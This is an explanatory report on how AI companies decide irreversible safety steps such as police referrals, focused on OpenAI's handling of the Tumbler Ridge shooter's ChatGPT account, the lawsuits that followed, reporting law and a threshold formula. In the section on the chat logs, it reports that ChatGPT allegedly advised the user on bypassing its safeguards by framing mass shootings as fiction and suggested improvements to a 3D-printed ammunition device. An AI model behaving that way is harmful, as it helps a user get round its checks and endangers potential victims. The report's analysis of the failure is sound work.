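# Who decides irreversible safety interventions at AI companies, and how dissent is recorded and reviewed

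## Which safety decisions cannot be undone

An irreversible intervention at an AI company is an act, or a failure to act in time, whose main effects the company cannot later undo. Examples include reporting a user to the police and keeping silent about a user who goes on to kill someone. Publishing a model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how the model behaves, is also irreversible because nobody can collect all the copies once strangers have made them.

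Decisions about individual users usually fall to a trust and safety team, which writes the rules for using a product, looks for people who break them, and chooses the response. At OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT, this work has widened quickly. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, published in Khaleej Times, reports that when some users began losing touch with reality, the company's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material. They did not yet search conversations for signs of self-harm or distress. By August 2025, OpenAI was saying publicly that its staff reviewed conversations in which users seemed to be planning violence, and that it might pass some of these cases to the police.

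A decision right is the recognised authority to make a given decision final, so an analyst who can only recommend a ban does not hold it. A referral is a company's voluntary report of a user to the police or another authority. The threshold is the level of risk at which the company's rules require it to act. Lowering the threshold produces more false alarms, which are interventions against people who would have done no harm, but fewer misses, where the company fails to intervene and serious harm follows. Escalation means passing a case, or a disagreement about a case, to someone with more authority.

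### Sorting the decisions

Reversibility is a matter of degree, and a company can sometimes take back its own act while the person it affected stays harmed. The main decisions differ in this respect, and also in who pays for a mistake and how long anyone has to think. (A trusted contact is an adult whom a ChatGPT user has nominated in advance to hear of a possible crisis.)

| Decision | What the company can undo | Who bears an error | Usual time to decide |
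|---|---|---|---|
| Banning an account | Almost all of it, by restoring access | The user, if the ban was a mistake; the user's victims, if a ban should have come sooner | Minutes to days |
| Telling a parent or trusted contact | Nothing already disclosed, though a second message can correct it | The user, whose private distress someone now knows about; in a miss, the user again | About an hour |
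| Referring a user to the police | Very little: it can send a correction but cannot call off an investigation | The user and the user's household; in a miss, the victims | Hours to days |
| Releasing model weights | Only future downloads from its own site | Anyone harmed by misuse of a copy; if the company holds back needlessly, those who would have used the model well | Weeks to months |
| Launching a model as an online service | Access, but not what users have already done with it | Users and third parties | Weeks to months |
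| Withdrawing a model | Nearly everything, if the company keeps the weights | People and businesses that rely on the model; if withdrawal comes late, those it harms | Hours in an emergency, otherwise months |
| Pausing training | The pause itself, by resuming from a saved copy, but not the lost time | The company, if the pause was needless; the public, if a needed pause never came | Hours to weeks |
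| Disclosing an incident | Factual errors, but not the loss of secrecy | Customers and outsiders, who may face copycat attacks after early disclosure or go unwarned after late disclosure | Hours to weeks |

The one-hour figure for a trusted contact comes from a target OpenAI has published; the other times are rough estimates. A company can nearly always delay a model release by another week because it picks its own launch date, but it doesn't know the date of an attack that a user may be planning.

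The people who decide are seldom the ones most harmed when they are wrong, and police referrals are the clearest example. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) describes the arrest of a 36-year-old Brazilian farmer accused of talking with ChatGPT for two months about killing his eight-year-old son and attacking the police. OpenAI passed information about him to the FBI, which forwarded it to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. He spent 54 days in custody and was released with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer denies his guilt and argues that OpenAI gave investigators only the man's messages, without ChatGPT's replies.

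The story is third-hand, from a Kyrgyz news site citing the BBC, and does not establish whether the referral was a false alarm or saved a child's life. OpenAI linked to it to support its claim that referrals help to disrupt violent plots. No correction from the company can give the man back the 54 days if he is innocent, but if he is guilty, the boy would have been harmed without the referral.

Critics raised the risk to innocent people as soon as OpenAI's referrals became widely known. Al-Sibai's *People Are Furious That OpenAI Is Reporting ChatGPT Conversations to Law Enforcement* collected reactions from readers, many of whom pointed out that armed police, who often lack training in calming people down, can make a mental health crisis worse. Al-Sibai also asked about swatting, in which someone impersonates another person and makes violent threats so that the police raid the victim's home.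 These objections don't show how often either harm occurs, but in both cases the harm starts when the police arrive, and by then the company cannot stop it.

### Why doing nothing can be irreversible

Waiting keeps a company's options open only while the harm is still some way off and the company is still learning about the user. Once an attack happens, it is too late to warn anyone, and the outcome for the victims is the same whether a reviewer dismissed the case or never read it. Deciding how many reviewers to employ is therefore also a safety decision. At OpenAI, a handful of people are responsible for reviewing millions of ChatGPT messages and cannot keep up with the disturbing ones, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help*.

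A ban can make it harder for the company to act later, because its detection systems work only on what people type into its own service. A banned user may open an account under another name, move to a competitor's chatbot or run a downloaded model at home. The company still has any old conversations it saved, but it gets no new evidence about whether the user is calming down or buying a weapon.

In a letter to Canada's AI minister, OpenAI's vice president of global policy wrote that the company had banned the Tumbler Ridge shooter's account in June 2025, before the shooting (O'Leary, 2026). OpenAI had a system for detecting banned users who return, but it missed the shooter's second account, which the company discovered only after the shooter's name became public.

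When staff ban a dangerous user, they should probably decide at the same time whether to make a referral, since they may never have better evidence than they have that day. Leaving the user connected in order to watch them would mean supplying a tool to someone the company believes may hurt people.

### Notices to parents and trusted contacts

A company can also alert someone close to the user, a step between banning the user and calling the police. OpenAI began with parents. Its *Introducing parental controls* (2025) describes a system in which a parent and a teenager link their accounts, and software looks for signs that the teenager may be thinking about self-harm. A small, specially trained team reviews what the software finds. If there are signs of acute distress, OpenAI contacts the parents by email, text message and phone alert, unless they have opted out, and shares only what they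 need to keep the teenager safe.

OpenAI openly said that it would rather sometimes raise a false alarm than stay silent when the danger is real. That seems right for most families, since a needless fright does far less harm than a missed suicide. It is less obviously right for a teenager whose parent is the cause of the distress, a case OpenAI did not discuss in the announcement.

There is little evidence on whether the notices arrive. The Center for Countering Digital Harm, a campaign group, tested ChatGPT with simulated children and reported that the promised notices did not arrive in almost all cases, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI's Child Safety Promises Fail in 41% of ChatGPT Responses, Report Finds* (2026). OpenAI had said this was the error it most wanted to avoid. The group says its research is helping Oregon's lawsuit against OpenAI, and the article, which follows the group's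 own release, doesn't give the number of accounts or crises simulated. The finding is a reason to ask OpenAI for figures, but not much more.

OpenAI introduced a version for adults in May 2026. According to *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026), a user nominates one adult, who must accept within a week. If software detects talk of self-harm that suggests a serious concern, ChatGPT first tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with them in person. A small team then reviews the case, if possible in under an hour. If the reviewers share the concern, the contact receives a short message with the general reason and no transcript. OpenAI's help page, *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT*, adds that a user who has received no such warning can assume that no reviewer will see the conversation and that the contact will not be notified.

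This warning gives users a chance to speak for themselves before anyone else learns of their distress. A drawback is that users can remove their contact at any time, presumably even just after the warning appears, and OpenAI does not explain whether that would stop a notice already under review. A police referral could hardly work this way, because warning a would-be attacker would give that person time to act.

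### One flagged conversation, step by step

Suppose a user writes to ChatGPT about a former manager over several evenings, angrily at first, and then asks how to find out when the manager leaves the office. OpenAI's post *Our commitment to community safety* (April 28, 2026) describes the steps that follow.

Software screens the conversation first. OpenAI uses classifiers (models that sort text into categories), reasoning models, blocklists and hash-matching, which compares files with digital fingerprints of known prohibited material. No person has judged this user at this stage, but people decided beforehand how strong a signal must be before the software raises a flag. O'Leary promised the Canadian government that OpenAI would reassess those settings periodically. If the required signal is too strong, the messages about the manager never reach a person, and none of the later steps can help.

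After a passage is flagged, a trained reviewer makes the first human judgement about this particular user. The reviewer looks at the passage, the surrounding conversation and any pattern in the user's behaviour over time, and tries to distinguish a plan from anger or fiction. The reviewer may then dismiss the case or lower its priority, conclude that the user has broken the rules, or escalate the case for closer review. Dismissal is easy to overlook as a decision because nothing visible happens, but it may be the last time anyone considers the case. The manager, who has the most to lose from a mistake, cannot object because the decision is made in private.

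If the user has broken a rule that carries a ban, OpenAI aims to revoke access at once, close the user's other accounts and block new ones. Somebody has to judge whether questions about a manager's movements amount to such a breach. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* also lists two milder penalties, warnings and limits on access, and says the choice depends on factors including severity and past violations. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) says that people who break its rules may lose access or face other penalties.

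OpenAI investigates a case in depth if it shows signs of serious real-world harm, and reserves this step for a limited number of cases. Staff assess the overall risk with structured criteria, which the company did not publish but which are presumably a fixed set of questions or ratings. Such a list makes it more likely that two investigators will look at the same facts, but they still have to judge for themselves whether the user means it. Mental health and behavioural experts help with the difficult cases.

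The investigation may end in dismissal, a ban, a referral to the police, or both a ban and a referral. OpenAI notifies the police when a person judges that conversations indicate an "imminent and credible" risk of harm to others. After that, the company can send the police more information, but it no longer controls what happens to the user or the manager.

According to OpenAI, users can appeal enforcement decisions such as bans by sending the company further information. Staff may then reassess the case, and a successful appeal reverses the penalty. OpenAI mentions no appeal against a referral to the police, and it is hard to see what one could achieve once the police have the file. The formal review therefore covers the decision that is easiest to undo. A referral needs a second review before it is made, and OpenAI does not make clear whether the in-depth investigation includes one by somebody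 new to the case.

### Who makes the final decision

OpenAI had given a simpler account eight months earlier in *Helping people when they need it most* (August 26, 2025). A small team trained on the usage policies reviewed users who seemed to be planning to harm others, and could take action, including banning accounts. If reviewers found an imminent threat of serious physical harm, OpenAI "may refer" the case to the police. It was not referring self-harm cases, out of respect for privacy. That exclusion began to look less firm within five weeks, when OpenAI announced that it was working out when to call emergency services if it detected a threat to a teenager's life and could not reach a parent.

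By April 2026 "notify" had replaced "may refer" in the description, which now also included the investigation stage, the structured criteria and the experts. Part of the difference could be a fuller description of existing practice, but some of it reflected a change in practice, since O'Leary had confirmed in February that the company had changed its referral protocol over the previous several months.

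The older text was more informative about authority than the April post because it assigned at least one power, banning, to a recognisable group of people. The April post uses "we" as the subject of nearly every sentence about a decision, as in "we determine", "we assess" and "we notify". An investigator may be able to send a referral alone, or may only be able to recommend one to a manager, a lawyer or an executive. Both arrangements fit the text, but they would work very differently in an emergency.

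OpenAI also did not explain what happens when a reviewer and an expert disagree, whether anyone records the disagreement, or how long a case may wait at each stage. It did not mention checking that the account holder typed the threats, which is the obvious defence against swatting. The most serious gap is that OpenAI did not say who makes the final decision. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI knew. It chose not to call the police* (2026), some of the employees who reviewed the account before the Tumbler Ridge shooting recommended telling the police, and the company's leadership overruled them. The process that OpenAI published three days after that article does not mention leadership at any step.

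## How OpenAI handled the Tumbler Ridge account

In June 2025, OpenAI banned the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, who lived in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in northern British Columbia, and decided not to tell the police about her. Eight months later she killed eight people. The decision has led to 41 lawsuits and a privacy investigation, so the public knows an unusual amount about it. Most of the information comes from OpenAI, which is defending itself, or from people suing it.

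### From the ban to the shooting

Van Rootselaar described gun violence to ChatGPT over several days that June, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, which summarizes a Wall Street Journal report. OpenAI's software flagged the account. One family's lawsuit gives the reason as "gun violence activity and planning", according to *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026).

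People then reviewed the account. O'Leary wrote to Canada's AI minister that the reviewers had to determine whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to refer the account to the police. OpenAI found that the user had broken the rules and banned her, but it "did not identify credible and imminent planning" that met its threshold for a referral. So OpenAI considered calling the police and decided against it. If that was a mistake, it was a different kind of mistake from never reading the messages.

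The Wall Street Journal reported that about a dozen employees discussed what to do. Some thought the messages were a sign of possible real violence and urged senior managers to contact the Canadian police, but management decided not to.

Van Rootselaar opened another account, which OpenAI's detection system missed. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026), which summarises a TechCrunch report, reports that OpenAI told a court she had complained about the newer updates to ChatGPT. She was therefore apparently still using it after OpenAI updated it in the autumn of 2025.

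On February 10, 2026, she killed her mother and her 11-year-old half-brother at home. She then went to Tumbler Ridge Secondary School, where she killed five students and an educational assistant before killing herself. About two dozen other people were injured. The Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) confirmed that OpenAI contacted them after the attack, according to *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT*, a news report carried by MCAC, a Maryland government site. In the same report, OpenAI said it had considered alerting Canadian authorities the year before.

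### The apology and the lawsuits

Canadian ministers met OpenAI on February 24, and O'Leary sent her letter two days later. She wrote that OpenAI had since made its referral criteria more flexible and would refer the same account if discovered today. In April, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote to the people of Tumbler Ridge that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted the police.

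Cia Edmonds, whose daughter Maya Gebala was shot in the head and neck, filed the first lawsuit against OpenAI in March, in the Supreme Court of British Columbia (Patriquin, 2026, *Mother of 12-year-old Tumbler Ridge shooting victim sues OpenAI*). MedBound Times, a news site, describes a claim over Gebala's injuries alleging that about 12 employees recommended telling the police. At the end of April, the families of seven victims, including Gebala, sued OpenAI in federal court in California, where the company has its headquarters (Sagan, 2026, *Tumbler Ridge victims’ families sue OpenAI*).

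Thirty more people who had been at the school, including students, teachers and a principal, sued OpenAI on September 2. That brought the total to 37 claims, according to Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*. In Winnipeg Free Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026), the province's premier, David Eby, blamed OpenAI for the new suits, saying it had walked away from mediation.

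British Columbia filed its own suit on September 21, seeking damages to pay for the recovery and a court order changing how OpenAI handles conversations that could lead to violence (Bot Mutiny, *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting*, 2026). By November, the local school district had also sued, and the total had reached 41 lawsuits (McIntyre, *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*, 2026).

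OpenAI began by asking the court in September to dismiss dozens of the claims, arguing that British Columbia, with its witnesses and records, was the right place to hear them. The plaintiffs replied on November 5 that nearly everyone involved in reviewing the account was in California.

On November 18, OpenAI and Altman asked the judge to throw out all 41 suits. They argued that they had no legal duty to warn the police, and that the First Amendment's free speech protections cover conversations with chatbots as they cover books and video games. OpenAI repeated on December 7 that it had no duty to warn.

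No court has yet tested the plaintiffs' account of what happened inside the company. On a motion to dismiss, an American judge generally assumes that the plaintiffs' facts are true and decides whether they would support a legal claim. If OpenAI wins such a motion, the suits could end without anyone establishing who made the decision.

### The dispute over who decided

The September complaints contain the most specific claim so far. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI's Intelligence and Investigations team found that the conversations "posed a credible threat of gun violence against real people" and recommended telling the RCMP. They say the global affairs team then overruled the investigators. Chris Lehane, a veteran political strategist, leads that team, which handles public relations, public policy and political relationships. One plaintiff, the teacher Deidre Rushlow, alleges that Lehane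 or someone in his chain of command made the decision and that Altman ratified it.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told Bond it was "absolutely false" that Lehane had been involved in the original referral decision or that the investigators reported to Lehane. Kwon said the investigators and the legal department report to him, and he denied that political or public relations factors played a role.

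The evidence for these claims varies a great deal, though news coverage often doesn't distinguish between them. In the table, a claim is "established" if OpenAI admits it or the police confirm it, "reported" if journalists heard it from people inside the company, and "alleged" if the plaintiffs make it in court. "Denied" means OpenAI has contradicted the claim.

| Claim | Status | Who makes it |
|---|---|---|
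| OpenAI's software flagged the account, people reviewed it, and the company banned it without telling the police | Established | O’Leary, for OpenAI |
| OpenAI considered alerting the Canadian authorities | Established | OpenAI, in MCAC |
| About a dozen employees discussed the account, and some urged senior managers to contact the police | Reported | The Wall Street Journal, in The Decoder |
| Two employees who reviewed the account saw a credible threat and recommended contacting the authorities | Alleged | Plaintiffs, in McIntyre |
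| About 12 employees recommended telling the police | Alleged | An earlier claim, in MedBound Times |
| Company leaders rejected the recommendation | Reported and alleged | The Wall Street Journal; the plaintiffs |
| Lehane, or someone under him, made the decision | Alleged; denied as to Lehane himself | Plaintiffs and Kwon, in Bond |
| Altman ratified the decision | Alleged | Plaintiffs, in Bond |
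| Politics or publicity influenced the decision | Alleged and denied | Plaintiffs and Kwon, in Bond |

The differing numbers may be compatible, since two reviewers could have made a formal recommendation that about ten colleagues then discussed, with some agreeing. The claim that all 12 recommended a referral is harder to reconcile with the Wall Street Journal's report that only some of the dozen did. The difference matters because a manager who rejects the advice of two people out of 12 is in a different position from one who rejects the advice of all of them.

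British Columbia alleges in its lawsuit that Altman and other leaders overruled the safety team. Bot Mutiny notes that the province cites the whistleblowers who spoke to the Wall Street Journal, so the province and the newspaper count as one source on this point. The province's account also differs slightly from Rushlow's, in which Altman only approved a decision somebody else had made.

Rushlow makes her claim about Lehane and Altman "on information and belief", a phrase lawyers use when a client believes something but does not know it firsthand. The plaintiffs may have a witness, or they may have inferred Lehane's role from his job. Lehane is not a defendant.

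Kwon firmly denied that Lehane made the decision, but Rushlow's claim also covers anyone who works under Lehane. In the remarks Bond quotes, Kwon does not mention Altman or say who made the decision. He is in a good position to know who reports to him, though he is defending the company and his own teams. For now, it seems reasonable to accept that some employees wanted a referral and that someone senior to them said no, and to treat any claim about who that was as unproven.

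### Testing the process

The public record does not establish who had the authority to decide on a police referral, because the three available accounts conflict. According to The Decoder, OpenAI's reviewers can bring in the police themselves if they see an immediate risk of serious physical harm. The September plaintiffs allege that Lehane and Altman approve referral decisions. Kwon said that the investigators and lawyers under him define and apply the standards, but he was speaking in September 2026 and did not say who makes the final decision.

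What "overruled" means here depends on how much authority the reviewers had. If they had the authority to make a referral, someone took that decision away from them. If they could only recommend one, a manager who turned them down was doing the manager's job, though the manager may have done it badly.

An OpenAI spokeswoman told the Wall Street Journal that a referral required a "credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others". O'Leary wrote that the threshold was credible and imminent *planning*, which is narrower, since people can be dangerous without telling a chatbot their plans. Both descriptions date from after the shooting, and neither is the text that staff were using in June 2025.

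The staff and their managers may have agreed that Van Rootselaar was dangerous and disagreed only about whether OpenAI's rule allowed a referral. The September plaintiffs say that the investigators found a "credible" threat, but the rule also required the risk to be imminent. In the claim that MedBound Times describes, however, the employees saw a possible imminent risk. If so, they and the managers interpreted the same messages differently.

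Whether anyone formally recorded the dissent is unknown. A discussion among a dozen people almost certainly left emails or chat messages, but a later reader would have to find them and piece them together, and still might not know whether the person who made the decision had read them. The public learned of the objections because whistleblowers talked to a newspaper.

Some staff reportedly urged senior managers to act, so they could evidently escalate the case. It is unclear what they could do after the managers refused, because no public account describes a further appeal to a named executive, the board's Safety and Security Committee or anyone outside the company. Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, told Bond that nobody examines AI companies' safety systems except those who profit from them. He is not presented as a witness to the 2025 decision, but every known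 step in that process was internal, which is consistent with his complaint.

OpenAI has also given no sign that anyone reviewed the case again before the shooting, which may be the worst weakness in the process. OpenAI had been changing its criteria for several months when O'Leary wrote her letter. If the new criteria were in force before February 10, applying them to accounts it had already banned for violence should have led OpenAI to give Van Rootselaar's name to the police before the attack.

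O'Leary did not give a date for the change, and some of it may have come after the shooting. Still, a company that lowers its threshold can review the cases that fell just short of the old one, starting with those its staff disagreed about. OpenAI could have done this without finding the other account, as long as it had kept the old file and had a reason to open it.

### Was the decision wrong?

OpenAI's decision turned out to be wrong, but the deaths do not by themselves show that its staff misjudged the evidence they had. Suppose OpenAI had reviewed a hundred accounts with similar messages, and one of those users had later killed someone. On the day of the review, that user's file would have looked no different from the others. Knowing what happened also makes the warning signs in the messages seem more obvious than they were.

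The attack came eight months after the ban, which suggests that the employees who feared real violence were right about the danger, and that OpenAI may have been right that an attack was not imminent. It is quite possible that managers correctly applied a bad rule. O'Leary's statement that OpenAI would refer the account today and Altman's apology both fit this reading, because neither O'Leary nor Altman said that anyone had misapplied the old criteria.

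To show that the decision was wrong on what OpenAI knew in June 2025, an investigator would need the messages in Van Rootselaar's banned account up to the day of the ban, kept apart from anything she wrote later. They would also need the version of the rule that staff had, the reviewers' assessment and the reasons for rejecting it. Similar cases would help too, because if OpenAI had referred other users to the police that spring on weaker evidence, its treatment of Van Rootselaar would be hard to defend. Threat-assessment experts who did not know the outcome could then read the file and say whether they would have called the police.

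Evidence that somebody had worried about bad publicity would also be damaging, because it would mean the decision was based partly on something outside the rule, even if the judgement about the threat was sound.

British Columbia also claims in its lawsuit that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy" (quoted in Weichel (2026), *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). That is possible, but how likely it was depends on what the police would have found in June 2025 and what they had the power to do. OpenAI has already told the court that the case involves local law enforcement, mental health treatment, firearms regulation and schools, which suggests that it will point to others who might have stopped the shooter.

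### The fight over documents and chat logs

The Decoder described the messages as involving gun violence "scenarios", while British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, called them "explicit, flagged threats" in a statement published by the Government of British Columbia (2026). Sharma later said that the province had asked OpenAI for the chats and that the company had refused.

The province's privacy commissioner, whose office is independent of the government, also asked OpenAI about its policies and practices and about how its products had interacted with Van Rootselaar. The office, which opened an investigation in June 2026, says OpenAI did not comply. In September it ordered the company to produce the information. OpenAI has asked the Supreme Court of British Columbia to review the order (Noovo Info, *OpenAI conteste une décision concernant la tuerie de Tumbler Ridge*, 2026). The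 office announced the challenge on October 27 (OIPC, *Newsroom*).

Even if the commissioner wins, the documents may contain little about the referral. The investigation is about whether ChatGPT used personal information appropriately in its replies, including whether they influenced people's behaviour. The policies OpenAI hands over might include its rules for calling the police, but the commissioner is not trying to find out who applied them in this case.

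The plaintiffs have had more success in getting the chat logs released. On December 3, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley of the federal court in Northern California refused to keep them sealed and ordered their release on December 8, according to CP24's *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). To keep the logs sealed, OpenAI had cited British Columbia's privacy law, the RCMP's continuing investigation and an American law that restricts disclosure of electronic communications. Corley found its reference to the privacy law vague and noted that neither the RCMP nor the province had asked for secrecy. She also found that OpenAI had not shown that the American law applies to ChatGPT.

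Corley allowed narrow redactions, which the plaintiffs had requested, of passages such as tactical advice and instructions for making weapons or explosives. The two sides have 14 days to meet and work out how to submit those conversations under seal. The redactions are sensible, but they could hide some of the messages most relevant to the June 2025 decision, since a user who asks how to make a weapon gives a reviewer reason to think a threat is credible.

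Parts of the conversations were already public. The magazine Mother Jones reported in September that ChatGPT had advised Van Rootselaar on getting around its safeguards by presenting mass shootings as fiction. In November, citing unnamed sources, it reported that the chatbot had praised an ammunition device she had made with a 3D printer and had later suggested improvements. These exchanges are relevant to the decision to ban her without a referral only if they took place before the ban.

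According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI told the court that ChatGPT had refused Van Rootselaar's prompts more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. OpenAI presents these figures as proof that the safeguards were working. But if many of the refusals came before the ban, the reviewers also had a striking pattern to consider.

The released logs should make it possible to put many of these exchanges in order, but they will not include what OpenAI's employees wrote to one another about her. The plaintiffs will probably get those messages only if their lawsuits survive the motion to dismiss.

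## Setting the threshold for telling the police

If OpenAI's managers correctly applied a bad rule to the Tumbler Ridge account, the company needed a better rule. Lawmakers have specified little of what such a rule should contain, and they let companies decide almost everything about how to handle threats of violence.

### What companies must report and what they may report

An American AI company has no discretion over whether to report child sexual abuse material it learns of. Under federal law (18 USC 2258A), an online provider that learns of apparent abuse material on its service must report it as soon as reasonably possible to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a non-profit clearinghouse. The provider doesn't have to search for the material, but it faces heavy fines if it knowingly fails to report what it finds. OpenAI files a report when it identifies abuse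 material or a child in danger, and NCMEC reviews the report before sending it to the police.

OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 of these reports for January to June 2026. They probably involve fewer users than that, because OpenAI may file several reports about one person. Reviewers in these cases mostly have to recognise existing material, such as an illegal picture, whereas with a threat they have to predict what somebody will do.

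No general federal law requires a company to report a threat against an adult. A federal statute, 18 USC 2702, restricts what providers may disclose from their users' communications but makes an exception for emergencies. Under that exception, a provider may, but need not, give the contents to a government body if it believes in good faith that a danger of death or serious physical injury requires disclosure without delay. OpenAI (2026) uses nearly the same test in its policy on emergency requests from the police.

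That statute, apparently the one at issue in the dispute over the Tumbler Ridge logs, may not cover chatbots. If it doesn't, OpenAI doesn't need an emergency exception to call the police, and the company is limited mainly by its own privacy promises and other privacy laws.

European law is stricter. Under Article 18 of the EU's Digital Services Act, a hosting provider must promptly inform the authorities if it learns of information that raises a suspicion of a crime threatening someone's life or safety. This includes crimes that are likely to happen. Suspicion is a low threshold, and the article does not require the danger to be imminent.

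It is unclear whether a chatbot company is a hosting provider, which the Act defines as a service that stores information supplied by a user at the user's request. ChatGPT saves conversations so that users can return to them, but users mainly ask it for answers, and the company's model writes half of the text. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* shows that its Irish subsidiary publishes a transparency report under the Act, so the company evidently accepts that the Act covers some of its services. Private chats could still fall outside Article 18. A cautious company would probably assume that saved chats are covered, but it would then need another legal basis for each disclosure in case it was wrong.

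### Whether a therapist's duty extends to OpenAI

In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar told a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, that he meant to kill a young woman. He did not name her, but the psychologist could easily have identified her as Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist asked the campus police to detain Poddar. They questioned him and let him go. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and Poddar killed her that October.

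In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the Supreme Court of California held that therapists must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim when they determine, or by the standards of their profession should determine, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence. American law does not usually require people to protect strangers from someone else's violence, but the court made an exception because of the special relationship between therapist and patient.

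OpenAI has told the court hearing the Tumbler Ridge cases that it had no duty to warn. The best argument against this position is that many people tell ChatGPT things they would otherwise tell a therapist, or nobody. OpenAI's staff also read some of these conversations to judge whether the user is dangerous, and consult mental health experts about the hard ones. Once they have concluded that someone is in danger, giving a warning is a small burden, and the potential victim has no other way of finding out.

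OpenAI can argue that its reviewers know far less than a therapist does. A therapist has accepted and met the patient and can ask what they meant, while a reviewer reads text by a stranger who may be writing a novel. Liability could also give the company a strong incentive to report almost everyone, because victims' families can sue if it misses a threat, but someone reported by mistake may never learn who reported them.

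California has since narrowed the therapist's duty. A therapist is now liable only if the patient has communicated a serious threat of physical violence against a reasonably identifiable victim, and can satisfy the duty by making reasonable efforts to tell both the victim and the police. This would make the duty easier to extend to a chatbot company in some cases than in others.

Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT* describes a lawsuit that fits the narrower duty quite well. The plaintiff, identified as Jane Doe, says OpenAI deactivated her stalker's account after flagging it for "Mass Casualty Weapons". A human team reviewed the account the next day. The account allegedly contained a conversation titled "Violence list expansion" and logs naming people he was targeting, yet OpenAI warned none of them. If that is accurate, the company had the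 names of potential victims. It is not publicly known whether the Tumbler Ridge shooter had named anyone before she was banned.

It seems reasonable to require a company to tell the police only when its own reviewers believe that an identifiable person is in serious danger. This would not make OpenAI responsible for noticing every threat in its users' messages. But it might tempt a company to review fewer conversations, since it could not be liable for failing to report a danger its reviewers had not recognized.

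### Canada's Bill C-34

On June 10, 2026, four months after the Tumbler Ridge shooting, the Canadian government introduced the Safe Social Media Act. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), the bill covers social media, chatbots and other online services, creates a regulator called the Digital Safety Commission, and bans social media accounts for children under 16.

The Parliament of Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026), as introduced, does not require chatbot companies to report dangerous users, although commentators disagree on this point. The nearest obligation is in section 51, which applies when a user expresses an intention to do something that could kill or seriously injure a person. The chatbot must immediately interrupt the conversation and direct the user to a crisis service where they can talk to a human being. The bill does not require anyone to tell the police or the person under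 threat.

Section 58 would require a chatbot company to send the Commission a digital safety plan describing the criteria and processes, "if any", that it uses to decide whether to notify the police. The words "if any" imply that companies would not have to have such a process. The company would also have to report how many notifications it made, to which agencies and in what circumstances. It would publish the plan, but without the circumstances of individual notifications.

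Some of the confusion probably comes from section 17, which requires the Commission to issue guidelines on when a company "should" notify the Royal Canadian Mounted Police. The Commission would first have to consult the police and the federal privacy commissioner. The guidelines would cover content that gives "reasonable grounds to suspect that there is a risk" of someone killing or seriously injuring another person. That threshold is much lower than OpenAI's, which is a credible and imminent risk, although the Commission could choose to recommend notification in only some of these cases.

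The law firm McCarthy Tétrault reads the bill as requiring companies to describe any protocols they have for reporting serious risks to the police and to disclose how often they use them. GALA, an alliance of advertising lawyers, says the Commission could issue guidance on contacting the police. Neither describes a duty to refer cases to the police.

The bill leaves a way to require police referrals later. Under section 52, chatbot companies must carry out any measures that the Commission's regulations prescribe for users who express an intention to kill or seriously injure someone. The Commission might try to include police referrals among those measures. A company could object that Parliament dealt with referrals separately in section 17 and chose guidelines for them. Even if regulations required referrals, section 12 would exempt companies from having to search their services for harmful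 content.

The bill had not become law by late August 2026. The House of Commons had not begun its second-reading debate by late July, according to the Parliament of Canada's *C-34, 45th Parliament, 1st session* (2026), and Parliament still listed the bill at that stage a month later.

### How likely an attack must be

Where the law leaves the choice to the company, the company has to compare the harm of a false alarm with the harm of a miss. Suppose a reviewer thinks a user will carry out an attack with probability *p*. Let *L* be the loss from the attack and *H* the harm a referral does to a harmless user, measured in the same units. Let *e* be the chance that a referral prevents an attack that would otherwise happen.

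If the company stays silent, the expected loss is *pL*. If it makes a referral, there is a probability of 1 − *p* that the user is harmless, which adds an expected harm of (1 − *p*)*H*. The referral may also fail to stop a real attacker, which adds *p*(1 − *e*)*L*. The company should therefore refer the user when

(1 − *p*)*H* + *p*(1 − *e*)*L* < *pL*

Subtracting *p*(1 − *e*)*L* from both sides leaves (1 − *p*)*H* < *peL*, which rearranges to

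*p* > *H* / (*H* + *eL*)

If an attack is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm and a referral has a 30% chance of preventing it, the threshold is 1/301, or about 0.33%. If the attack is 100 times as bad, the threshold is 1/31, or about 3.2%.

| Chance that a referral prevents the attack | Threshold if *L* = 100*H* | Threshold if *L* = 1,000*H* |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.1% | 0.99% |
| 30% | 3.2% | 0.33% |
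| 60% | 1.6% | 0.17% |

All of these thresholds are lower than most people would guess from the word "credible". A reviewer who thinks a user has a 4% chance of killing someone thinks the user probably won't do it, but should still refer the user to the police under any of these assumptions except the one in the top left of the table.

The formula does not measure how bad a false alarm is. A false alarm might lead to an awkward conversation with a police officer, weeks in custody, or death in a confrontation with armed police. The loss from an attack also depends on what the user is threatening to do, so a company should not use the same ratio for a fistfight and a school shooting.

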